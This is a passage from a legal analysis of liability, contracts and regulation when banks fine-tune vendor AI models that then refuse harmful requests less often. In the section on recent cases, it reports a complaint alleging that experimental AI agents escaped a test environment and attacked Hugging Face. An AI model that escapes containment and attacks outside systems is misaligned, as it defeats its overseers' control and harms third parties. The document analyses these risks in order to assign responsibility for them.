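To prove negligence, the customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm through that failure. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explains that a company owes this duty under Florida law if its conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and it can control that risk. The bank easily meets both conditions. The vendor of an open-weight model can't control the risk after release, but it could have chosen what to warn customers about before then.

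A classic test of reasonable care, from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the harm it would prevent (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Skipping the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a safety test costs the bank $5,000 and a serious injury would cost $2 million. Skipping the test is negligent if the test had more than a 1 in 400 chance of preventing such an injury. Juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but a bank would struggle to justify skipping a test that cheap.

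Under strict product liability, the customer has to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The component-parts doctrine determines when the maker of a part is liable for the finished product. *Garcia* is the most useful case here. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of talking to Character Technologies' chatbots, and she sued the company and Google. The court let most of her claims proceed, including one against Google as a component maker. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong.

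The court said a component maker can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product and that integration caused the defect. Publishing technology that somebody else imitates doesn't count as supplying a component. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology and the computing services the chatbot needed, and this was enough for her claim to proceed.

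By that reasoning, a vendor that hosts the bank's fine-tuning, supplies the computers and tests the result looks more like a participant than one that only publishes weights. But the court also cited a case in which a company hadn't participated enough even though it had designed car seats with a carmaker. The bank's customer might therefore not win on this point even against a hosting vendor.

A customer could also argue that the model was defective when the vendor delivered it, because a model sold for fine-tuning shouldn't lose its refusals after training on harmless data. This is probably the best design claim against a vendor that had no part in the fine-tuning. But many states require proof of a safer design that the vendor could reasonably have used. Guo and colleagues found that even heavy extra safety training didn't prevent the loss, so the customer may not be able to identify a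 safer design.

### When the vendor answers that the bank changed the product

Traditionally, a seller isn't strictly liable if somebody substantially changed the product after it left the seller's hands. States disagree about what happens when the seller could have foreseen the change. In California, a modification generally excuses the seller only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. A vendor can hardly call fine-tuning unforeseeable if it sells fine-tuning as a feature, and since 2023 it can't easily call the loss of refusals unforeseeable either.

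New York law is more favourable to sellers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the altered machine, even if the alteration was foreseeable. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer may still be liable for failing to warn about the dangers of foreseeable modifications.

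The meat grinder is a good analogy for fine-tuning, except that the grocery store could see the missing guard, while the bank can't see that its chatbot has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. That strengthens the case for requiring the vendor to warn the bank. A general instruction to "run your own evaluations" is weaker than a warning that fine-tuning on harmless data can reduce refusals and that customers should compare the model before and after. The specific warning greatly strengthens the vendor's defence, and greatly weakens the bank's if the bank ignores it.

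The vendor probably can't defend itself by arguing that measured losses vary too widely for it to have known how much safety this bank's data would remove. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) is about autonomous agents, but it cites the general principle that a defendant has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about.

Foreseeing that some refusals will disappear is different from foreseeing that a particular user will hurt someone. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This argument would be even stronger for a vendor if the user was talking to the bank's chatbot on the bank's own servers.

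Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the vendor as developer and to the bank as modifier and user. Both can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so they can still blame each other.

### The bank's own duties to its customers

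A customer with a purely financial loss often doesn't need product liability at all, because banks already owe their customers specific duties.

Suppose the fraudster who learned how to defeat the identity check steals all $40,000 in a US customer's account through electronic transfers. Under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who reports unauthorised transfers promptly generally bears no more than $50 of the loss, and the bank bears the rest whether or not the chatbot helped. The customer doesn't have to know that the bank fine-tuned a model, so a claim under the Act is far better than a lawsuit about a defective model. The Act covers most electronic transfers by consumers but generally not wire transfers.

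The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids banks from treating applicants worse because of race, religion, sex and certain other characteristics, and entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. If a bank used something like Seth and colleagues' assistant to decide on loans, applicants could sue it, and it could not defend itself by showing that the vendor's original model was already biased. The vendor's liability is less clear. Blycha and colleagues note that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a plaintiff pursue a claim that the supplier of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. A similar argument might work against a vendor that effectively makes a bank's credit decisions, but it is a poor fit for the supplier of a general-purpose model.

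The closest precedent for bad advice is a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, and the passenger didn't have to show why the chatbot was wrong or who had trained it. The case was a small claim and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the same argument would probably fail for a bank too.

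### What courts have decided about AI as a product

The *Garcia* court treated the Character.AI app as a product only for claims about its design, such as missing age checks and chatbots programmed with human mannerisms, and not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the app. A customer suing the bank would therefore argue that the bank had removed refusals and installed no filter, while the bank would argue that the claim was really about the chatbot's words. The court also wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

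The parties in *Garcia* settled before the court ruled on the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that courts haven't adopted a general theory of duty or defect for such cases, and that causation and proof remain central.

A larger test may come in California, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, argue that ChatGPT didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. If a jury accepts that standard, it could easily extend to a bank's chatbot. But these cases concern chatbots OpenAI built and ran itself, so they won't show how courts would divide responsibility between a vendor and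 a customer that changed the model.

*People v. OpenAI Foundation* doesn't answer that question either. California sued on November 16, 2026, over OpenAI's internal testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental AI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and deliberately tested them without the safeguards it uses in public releases. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance and wants penalties and court orders rather than compensation for individuals.

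The case was still at the complaint stage in early December. If the state wins, claimants could cite the case to argue that a developer should foresee the results of running a model without its safeguards. The precedent would help them only indirectly against a bank that removed refusals by accident.

Congress might change the rules first. In October 2026, several senators from both parties proposed holding the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

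### Two harmed customers

Suppose a customer who is behind on bills asks the bank's chatbot how to reconnect electricity that the utility has cut off. The vendor's original model would have refused, but the fine-tuned chatbot gives instructions. The customer follows them and is badly burned.

Another customer asks whether to move $60,000 of retirement savings into a single speculative fund. The original model declines to recommend it and suggests seeing an adviser. The fine-tuned chatbot recommends the fund, which then loses half its value.

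| Claim | Burned customer | Customer who lost savings |
|---|---|---|
| EU, against the bank | Fairly strong under the directive | Outside the directive, so depends on contract and national law |
| EU, against the vendor | Possible, especially if the vendor hosted the fine-tuning | Weak |
| US, against the bank | Negligence, and perhaps strict liability | Negligent misrepresentation, or consumer and investment law |
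| US, against the vendor | Possible, mainly for failing to warn the bank | Weak, because product liability generally excludes purely financial loss |

The main weakness in the burned customer's claim is their own behaviour. Reconnecting the supply was dangerous and probably illegal, and both EU and US law allow courts to reduce damages when the injured person was at fault. The bank could also argue that nobody expects a bank's chatbot to be safe on electrical questions, but that argument would be weak if the chatbot answered in the same confident tone it uses for questions about cards.

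The other customer has to show that it was reasonable to rely on a chatbot meant for questions about accounts and cards. A clear notice that the chatbot doesn't give investment advice would help the bank here, though it would do little under the EU directive. If the customer loses, nobody compensates them for the chatbot's failure to refuse. Otherwise, the bank pays first, and whether it can recover anything from the vendor depends mostly on the contract between them.

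### Proving that fine-tuning made the difference

Either customer may have to prove that the model's answer caused the loss. The burned customer might have found the same instructions elsewhere, and the investor might have bought the fund anyway. Safety tests run before and after fine-tuning can't show what either customer would have done without the answer.

The test can help settle whether the original model would have refused. A customer suing only the bank may not need to prove that. Under the EU directive, a defect in the finished chatbot counts however it arose. For negligence, it may be enough that testing the tuned model alone would have revealed the problem and led the bank to fix it. Comparing the tuned model with the original matters much more in a claim against the vendor, and when the two companies divide the damages.

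In the running example, harmful answers rose from 15 to 35. Even if only these totals survive, at least 20 of the 35 must be new. If *h*₀ is the number of harmful answers before fine-tuning and *h*₁ the number afterwards, the share that is new is at least

1 − *h*₀ / *h*₁ = 1 − 15/35 = 57%.

Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so 57% would be just enough if the customer's question resembled the test prompts. The formula gives more than half only when fine-tuning has more than doubled the number of harmful answers. US courts sometimes use the same arithmetic in toxic-substance cases, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. If the tuned model had given 25 harmful answers, the minimum would be 40%, and the totals alone wouldn't settle the issue.

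The results for each prompt are better evidence, because they show that 28 of the 35 answers, or 80%, were new. But the best evidence is the customer's own conversation. If the bank saved it along with the original and tuned versions of the model, an expert could put the customer's question to each version 100 times. If the original answered four times and the tuned version 60 times, a court could be fairly confident that the model answered the customer because of the fine-tuning.

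Such a result can help the vendor as much as the customer, because it supports the argument that the defect arose after delivery. If the original model also answered most of the time, the customer has a stronger claim that the component was defective from the start, and the bank has a stronger claim for a contribution.

If nobody ran a test, the bank has no damaging result to hand over. The EU directive reduces the advantage of not testing. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, including documents compiled from existing records. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court probably can't order the defendant to run a new safety test.

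The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the customer shows that either is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the customer doesn't have to explain how the model works. The bank can rebut the presumption with evidence, but it would have little if it had never tested its chatbot.

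In the United States, the customer can demand documents before trial and hire an expert to test the original and fine-tuned models, if both still exist. With a hosted model, the vendor may have retired the original by then. In the EU, claimants can generally sue up to ten years after a product goes on the market or into service, much longer than vendors usually keep a hosted model running.

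## What do providers promise and control when customers fine-tune?

Providers promise very little about a model's safeguards once a customer has fine-tuned it. Their standard terms make the customer responsible for how it uses the model's answers, and the indemnities they advertise cover copyright and similar claims, not injuries or stolen money. Hosts check fine-tuning jobs, but a bank's harmless data can pass every check and still leave it with a model that refuses harmful requests less reliably. A bank that wants better terms has to negotiate them, usually with a company that has much more bargaining power.

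### What the standard terms cover

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's legal costs and damages when a third party brings a certain kind of claim. The large hosts offer one for intellectual property (IP) claims, mainly in case a model's output copies somebody's work. OpenAI's is in its services agreement, which its *Service terms* (2026) supplement. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions a customer has to meet. AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Google Cloud make similar promises. The table also includes two licences for open weights: Meta's for Llama 3.3, and Apache 2.0, which OpenAI uses for gpt-oss-120b.

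| Terms | What the provider covers | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agreement of May 2025 and service terms of November 2026 | IP claims over the service and its output | Excludes claims arising from "modification" by others; customer must have had the right to use its training files |
| AWS, May 2026 | IP claims over the output of Amazon's own models | No cover if the infringement wouldn't have happened without the fine-tuning |
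| Microsoft, conditions dating mostly from December 2023 | IP claims over output | Not among the conditions, but customer must keep required filters on and test its own product |
| Google Cloud, May 2026 | IP claims over training data and output | Has a separate definition for a "Modified Google Model" |
| Llama 3.3 licence, December 2024 | Nothing; the user indemnifies Meta | Allowed |
| Apache 2.0, 2004 | Nothing | Allowed |

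It is unclear whether OpenAI's exclusion for "modification" covers hosted fine-tuning, because the bank supplies the data but OpenAI's servers change the weights. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, excluded "fine-tuning, customization, or modification". A bank could argue that OpenAI narrowed the exclusion by dropping "fine-tuning" and "customization", but "modification" could easily include both.

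Under AWS's clearer rule, the customer keeps the indemnity unless the fine-tuning caused the infringement. AWS and the customer can check this by giving the same prompt to the original and tuned models. The same rule would work well for harmful answers, but AWS applies it only to infringement. A customer that picks another company's model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting and customising models, may also have to accept that company's licence, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

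Even the IP promises are narrower than they sound. Berry (2025), an analyst who follows Microsoft's licensing, concluded that few customers would meet the conditions of Microsoft's promise. When Microsoft extended that promise to its OpenAI models, a spokesperson said in a TechCrunch story, which AIPressRoom reposted, that it covered Microsoft's training data but not a customer's. On May 29, 2026, Google Cloud changed the name and definition of what it had called a "Fine-Tuned Google Model", so a bank that tuned Gemini before then should check how the new definition applies to its model.

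### Who bears the loss when the chatbot harms someone

A provider's general terms apply when a fine-tuned model harms people. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they suit its purpose. OpenAI promises that the service will work as documented, so a bank would have a claim if OpenAI skipped a safety test described in its documentation. But OpenAI excludes indirect losses and limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas, which summarises companies' terms, reports a similar limit in the current version of the agreement. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), describes 12-month caps as usual in vendor contracts.

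The customer promises much more in return. It indemnifies OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications, and the cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

Suppose the bank pays $200,000 a year under terms like these, and the burned customer from the previous section wins $2 million. If the customer collects from the bank, the bank can normally recover at most $200,000 from the vendor, and perhaps nothing, because the vendor would argue that the payment is an indirect loss. If the customer collects from the vendor, the vendor can ask the bank for the whole $2 million. Either way, the bank bears nearly all the loss, even if a court thinks the vendor was partly to blame.

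The bank could argue that the cap doesn't apply because the vendor was grossly negligent, which might be true if the vendor knew fine-tuning would badly weaken refusals and hid it. The bank could also argue that the contract doesn't clearly make it cover the vendor's own negligence, since some US courts won't let a company pass on that cost without clear wording.

The bank is also responsible for what people do through its chatbot, and must not let them break the law, violate OpenAI's policies or bypass safety measures. Breaking these rules can expose the bank to claims for indirect losses. If a service OpenAI sold accidentally trained refusals out of the model, OpenAI would have a weak argument that the bank had bypassed a safety measure. Meta's licence requires Llama users to follow an acceptable use policy, while Apache 2.0 has no usage rules.

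### What the host's checks catch

A host can intervene at four points, and the bank in the running example could get past all of them without trying to.

| Control | What it can catch | Why the bank's chatbot gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | Harmful examples | The 20,000 customer-service records contain none |
| Testing the tuned model | Large losses in the host's own categories | A 93% refusal rate may still pass, and the categories may not include bank fraud |
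| Filters and abuse detection | Requests and answers of the kinds the host looks for | Polite advice about an identity check may look like ordinary customer service |
| Withdrawing access | Violations that somebody has noticed | Nobody has noticed any |

These checks still help against customers who upload harmful data, and some may also help when the data is harmless, as Fraser and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini suggest. But a bank can't rely on a protection that OpenAI hasn't described and could change.

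Providers' privacy promises limit who besides the customer can check a tuned model's safeguards. On Bedrock, AWS may run automated abuse detection, but it promises not to access a customised model except to run the service or comply with the law, and the model's original developer can't access it at all. Microsoft promises that OpenAI won't receive customers' training data and that each tuned model is for the customer's use only. A bank needs promises like these because its training data contains customer records, but they leave the original developer unable to find out whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The bank could solve this by letting the host test the tuned model and send the developer only the scores.

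OpenAI can suspend a customer that violates its policies, or suspend the service in a security emergency. It promises to make reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow. Suspension could stop a dangerous chatbot quickly, but it could also cut off the bank's honest customers because of what a few fraudsters did.

### Which models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, along with every model customers fine-tuned from them. Its self-serve fine-tuning ends eight days earlier, so a bank that trains a model on January 5 could use it for only nine days. OpenAI announced the shutdown on October 14, 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less.

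OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an earlier version of the same schedule, lists tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on October 23, 2026. So after January, OpenAI will have few if any self-serve tuned models left, unless a customer arranges dedicated capacity. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but the bank won't be able to repeat its fine-tuning on that model through the self-serve platform.

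The same model can stay available longer on another host. In February 2026, Microsoft planned to keep tuned GPT-4o models running until March 31, 2027, and tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after it stops accepting training jobs for them. AWS's terms still provide for fine-tuning on Bedrock, and Google's terms provide for modified Google models. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or a material function, though a bank would want to know whether that covers retiring a single model.

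### Why banks struggle to get better terms

In May 2026, four US trade associations for banks and financial technology firms reported that large AI and cloud companies often refuse to give banks test results, audit rights or contractual protections (Consumer Bankers Association, *Third Party Risk Management*, 2026). The associations had held a roundtable with banks, current and former supervisors, and technology companies including Anthropic. They said that banks of all sizes face these refusals, but small banks have the most trouble. Because so few companies sell leading models, banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere".

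The associations asked supervisors not to criticise a bank for lacking information that no vendor will provide. They also wanted a way to report vendors that refuse to cooperate. Supervisors could use those reports to decide which vendors to examine under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them inspect companies that serve banks. Even the possibility of an inspection might make vendors more cooperative.

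The complaint is credible, although it comes from banks that would benefit from lighter supervision. It is weaker for fine-tuning than for other uses of AI because a bank can download open weights instead of renting a model, though it then gives up even the vendor's limited promises. The US government got better terms in the version of OpenAI's agreement it approved in April 2026. That version doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI, and its liability cap doesn't apply to injuries or deaths caused by OpenAI's negligence. The government probably owes these terms more to federal contracting law than to bargaining, so a bank can't expect to get them by asking.

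Banks at the roundtable said that detailed supervisory guidance helps them negotiate because they can show a reluctant vendor what supervisors expect. They worried that shorter guidance would take away this advantage, and the replacement that the agencies proposed in September is close to what they feared.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes the other way and prescribes contract terms. Since January 2025, Article 30 has required a financial firm's contracts for digital services to describe the service and its quality, and to set termination rights and minimum notice periods. The provider must help with an incident involving its service at no extra cost, or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include:

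- precise performance targets
- notice of developments that could materially affect the provider's ability to meet them
- rights to inspect and audit the provider
- an adequate transition period when the firm leaves

An EU bank could use the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) to ask for a minimum refusal rate as a performance target, but it might not be entitled to one. A chatbot that answers questions about bank cards may not support a critical function, and vendors usually take "performance" to mean speed and uptime. DORA also covers only services supplied on an ongoing basis, so it probably doesn't apply to Meta when a bank just downloads Llama.

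Some participants at the American roundtable thought DORA was too prescriptive, especially about subcontractors. That objection is hard to reconcile with wanting detailed guidance to show vendors. A binding rule helps a bank negotiate with a vendor partly because neither side can waive it.

### Insurance

A bank that can't pass the risk to its vendor may not be able to insure it either. According to American Banker's opinion piece, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 1, 2026, using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. Each insurer decides whether to use the wording, so a bank has to read its own policy.

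General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage, so the exclusion would matter most for the burned customer. A claim by the customer who lost retirement savings would more likely fall under the bank's professional liability insurance, which has its own terms and exclusions.

The piece also cites a report by the insurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The count probably started very low, because ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022. The figure helps explain why insurers are nervous, but a bank can't use it to estimate how likely its own chatbot is to cause a claim. A bank should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a vendor model that the bank has fine-tuned.

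### Clauses that would settle the running example

The bank and its vendor could settle most of their argument in advance with five clauses. The periods below are suggestions.

| Clause | What the companies would agree | Effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline report | Vendor supplies refusal results for each category, with the settings, scoring method and a test the bank can repeat, and warns that harmless data can weaken refusals | The bank would have known about the 97% rate and the need to check it again |
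| Notice of changes | Vendor gives six months' notice of new versions, retirements and changes to filters or safety tests, and keeps the old version running meanwhile | The bank could compare the versions before customers used the new one |
| Right to test | Bank may send harmful prompts to both versions without breaking the usage rules | The bank could run its 500 prompts without risking suspension |
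| Shared incident data | Each company reports serious harmful answers within five working days and keeps the relevant logs and model versions | The vendor could warn other banks, and an expert could later test both versions |
| Indemnity | A company that skipped a required test covers the other's losses from harm the test would probably have prevented | The bank would pay if it had received the report and tested only service quality |

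The standard terms leave gaps in what customers can learn about a model's safeguards. OpenAI promises to notify customers of an update that "materially reduces the Services functionality", but an update that makes the model refuse less often may not count, since the model may seem more functional. Its yearly audit reports cover security but not refusals. A bank that tests the model itself without a contractual right to do so could have its account flagged, as Fraser and colleagues did.

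The indemnity is the most ambitious clause, but large providers already use both of the ideas behind it. Microsoft defends a customer against copyright claims only if the customer can produce its own test report, and gives customers six months to meet new conditions. AWS asks whether the infringement would have happened without the fine-tuning. A contract about safeguards could combine them:

| What happened before launch | Who bears the loss |
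|---|---|
| Vendor supplied the baseline report, bank skipped its test | Bank |
| Vendor didn't supply the report, bank tested as well as it could | Vendor |
| Both skipped their part | Half each |
| Both did their part, but harm happened anyway | Vendor if the original model gives the same answer, otherwise the bank |

If both companies had done their part and the bank had launched with the remaining risks, the vendor would be responsible for seven of the 35 harmful answers in the bank's test and the bank for 28. The contract should specify the number of prompts, the scoring method, the largest acceptable drop and how many times an expert asks each version the disputed question. Otherwise, either company could satisfy the contract with a superficial test.

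A vendor could fairly object to the last row, because no model refuses every harmful request. A vendor that openly reported a 3% failure rate wouldn't want unlimited liability for those failures across thousands of customers, and it might raise its prices or refuse to sign. Asking for a cap of several times the annual fee would be more realistic than asking for no cap. With a cap of five times the fee, the bank in the earlier example could recover up to $1 million instead of $200,000.

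When a bank downloads open weights, the licence is usually its only contract with the model's provider. The bank could pay a hosting company or a specialist to run the baseline test and accept liability for mistakes in it. Otherwise, the bank has to run the test itself and bear any loss from its mistakes.

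## How should responsibility be divided?

The most defensible division assigns each safety test to the company that can run it most cheaply, while the bank decides whether to release the chatbot and is responsible for that decision. With hosted fine-tuning, the provider would test whether safeguards have weakened in general, and the bank would test for harms specific to its business. With open weights, the bank has to run both tests, so the provider's main job is to supply a good general test and warn that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Three rival positions are each partly right.

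### The firm that changes the model answers for it

Bank supervisors start from this principle, and there are good reasons for it. An examiner or a harmed customer can question one company without having to work out which company caused what.

Aviation has a similar rule. As Williams and colleagues explain, a company that modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, and must show how the change affects the whole aircraft as well as the new part. The bank in the running example tested only the model's customer service, which is the equivalent of testing only the new part.

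Regulators are also reluctant to excuse firms that say they didn't understand their own systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system that the Dutch tax authority used to mark thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument.

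Williams and colleagues considered writing the principle into law. Firms that fine-tune models might have to register, update the original model's documentation, test the modified model, replace damaged safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification. But the rules could cover thousands of firms and individuals, including start-ups, and there may be too few experts to do the safety work well for all of them.

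The principle's main weakness is that the company that should answer for a chatbot isn't always the one best able to make it safe. A bank can be fully responsible for the refusals its chatbot loses in fine-tuning and still be bad at measuring that loss. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for AI agents could deter companies from using them if they have no practical way to manage or insure against the risk. Banks that fine-tune models could be in much the same position.

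### The provider limits and monitors changes

Governments could instead put the duty on the few companies that train foundation models. Williams and colleagues list what a law might require of them:

- testing, before release, how customers' changes could increase risk
- leaving a safety margin, or "buffer", for the changes customers are likely to make
- vetting customers
- blocking large modifications, such as those that use more than 10% of the original computing power
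- monitoring fine-tuning, and withdrawing access if it has damaged the safeguards

In the running example, advance testing and a safety margin would help, but vetting wouldn't, because the bank is a respectable customer with an ordinary purpose. The 10% limit wouldn't cover the bank, which used a tiny fraction of that amount. The EU's compute threshold has the same flaw. Monitoring would help if the provider compared the model's refusals before and after tuning. Withdrawing access is a crude response to a drop of four percentage points, and telling the bank and giving it time to fix the model would be better.

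Williams and colleagues also suggest licences that forbid degrading safeguards through fine-tuning. A bank could break such a licence without knowing that its chatbot's refusals had weakened. Unless the provider also supplied a test for this, the clause would move the blame to the bank without preventing any harm.

Strict duties on providers have drawbacks too. A provider might forbid useful modifications to protect itself, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it was monitoring them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties are impractical for open-weight models.

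A softer approach would rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. Williams and colleagues think guidance could help customers press providers for information, and it needs no new legislation. But firms can ignore guidance, and tort law usually applies only after somebody has been hurt.

They recommend that governments issue guidance to both sides now, include customers' modifications in any rules for providers, and add duties for fine-tuning firms only if the harm from modified models justifies it. Accidental losses of safeguards could easily escape the extra duties they sketch. Those duties would apply to a firm that modified a regulated model and significantly altered its safeguards, "either intentionally or knowingly". They would also apply if the firm had other reasons to believe that the risk might be unacceptable, such as an explicit warning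 from the provider.

The bank did not know it had altered the safeguards, so without such a warning the duties probably would not apply to it. They could apply if it had tested the chatbot and found that it now answered requests it used to refuse. A rule like this could reward firms for not testing. Reed and colleagues describe the same problem in regulation more widely, where a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. Governments could fix this by extending the duties to firms that would have discovered the change with a reasonable test.

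### Each company answers for what it controls

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", with the regulated firm still primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI to banks, funded their research. Keeping banks primarily responsible suits Microsoft, but Reed and colleagues also argue that regulation should cover suppliers, which suits it less.

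Dividing responsibility by control works well for the safeguards around the model. The provider should answer for a filter that breaks while the provider is running it, and the bank should answer for choosing not to install a filter when it downloads the weights.

Responsibility for lost refusals is harder to divide because, in hosted fine-tuning, the bank controls the training data, the provider controls the weights and the training procedure, and the loss comes from the combination. Both companies can make choices that are reasonable on their own and still produce a model that neither would have approved.

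Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm may not learn of a risk: its supplier keeps the information confidential, the supplier doesn't know either, or the risk appears only when somebody combines the parts. A duty to share information addresses the first problem, but the other two remain until somebody tests the finished model. The vendor and the firm that fine-tuned the model can both send prompts to it if it is hosted, so control doesn't determine which of them should do the testing.

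The principle can also reward a company for giving up control. A provider that releases open weights can no longer monitor users, so it might claim to have no responsibility. It would be fairer to count the release itself and its accompanying warnings as things the provider controlled.

### Duties go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Legal economists call this party the cheapest cost avoider. The idea is to minimise the total cost of harm and of preventing it.

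Suppose a bank's fine-tuned chatbot has a 6% chance of a general failure, such as giving dangerous instructions, and a 4% chance of a failure specific to banking, such as explaining how to defeat the identity check. Either failure would cost $1 million. The provider already has a safety test that catches 90% of general failures, and can run it on the tuned model for $2,000. The bank could build and run an equivalent test for $20,000. Only the bank knows enough to test for banking failures. That test costs $15,000 and catches 80% of them.

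If the provider runs the general test and the bank runs its own, the net benefit is

(0.06 × 0.9 × $1,000,000) + (0.04 × 0.8 × $1,000,000) − $17,000 = $69,000.

| Who tests | Cost of tests | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider runs the general test, nobody runs the banking test | $2,000 | $54,000 | $52,000 |
| Bank runs both | $35,000 | $86,000 | $51,000 |
| Provider runs the general test, bank runs the banking test | $17,000 | $86,000 | $69,000 |

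These figures are invented, and some of the conclusions depend on them. Using the provider's test alone is slightly better than having the bank run both tests, but that would reverse if the chance of a banking failure were 5% instead of 4%. The advantage of splitting the work is more robust. Splitting is always $18,000 cheaper than having the bank run both tests, because the general test costs the provider that much less. It is also better than using the provider's test alone whenever the chance of a banking failure is above about 1.9%, because the bank's test is then worth its cost.

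The example also assumes that someone can fix every failure a test catches without side effects. In practice, repairs can fail or make a model refuse ordinary requests, so the true benefit would be smaller.

With open weights, the provider never sees the tuned model, so the bank has to run both tests, and the net benefit falls from $69,000 to $51,000. But the provider can still publish its prompts, scoring software and results for the original model. If this cut the bank's cost for the general test from $20,000 to $5,000, the net benefit would rise to $66,000. Preparing these materials might cost the provider $150,000, and the savings across ten banks would equal that amount.

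Either company might still skip its test. A company that considers only its own losses will pay for a test if its share of the loss avoided exceeds the cost. The provider's test costs $2,000 and avoids $54,000 in losses, so the provider would run it if it bore 4% of the loss from general failures. The bank's test costs $15,000 and avoids $32,000, so the bank would need to bear 47% of the loss from banking failures.

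Under standard contracts, the provider may bear less than 4%. The bank could pay the provider to run the test, and any price between $2,000 and $20,000 would leave both better off. That bargain could fail if the bank doesn't know refusals can weaken, or if the provider won't share the results. A modest liability for providers would therefore do a lot of good. The case for a firm duty is stronger for the bank's test, because it is more expensive and much of the harm may fall on other people.

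Nobody knows the real probabilities, and courts and regulators are poor at estimating them, which is a good reason not to recalculate the division for every chatbot. But they don't need precise figures to see that a provider with a working test can rerun it more cheaply than each customer can build one, or that fraud investigators know more about bank fraud than a model developer does.

### What happens when rules target only one company

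The cost example treats each company's behaviour as fixed, but a duty on one can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this as a game. A regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies, which then agree how to share their revenue. The provider builds a model with safety level *β*₀, and the fine-tuning firm raises it to *β*₁. If the provider's share of revenue is *δ*, the profits are

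provider: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

fine-tuning firm: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

where *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Provider's level | Final level | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
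|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the fine-tuning firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
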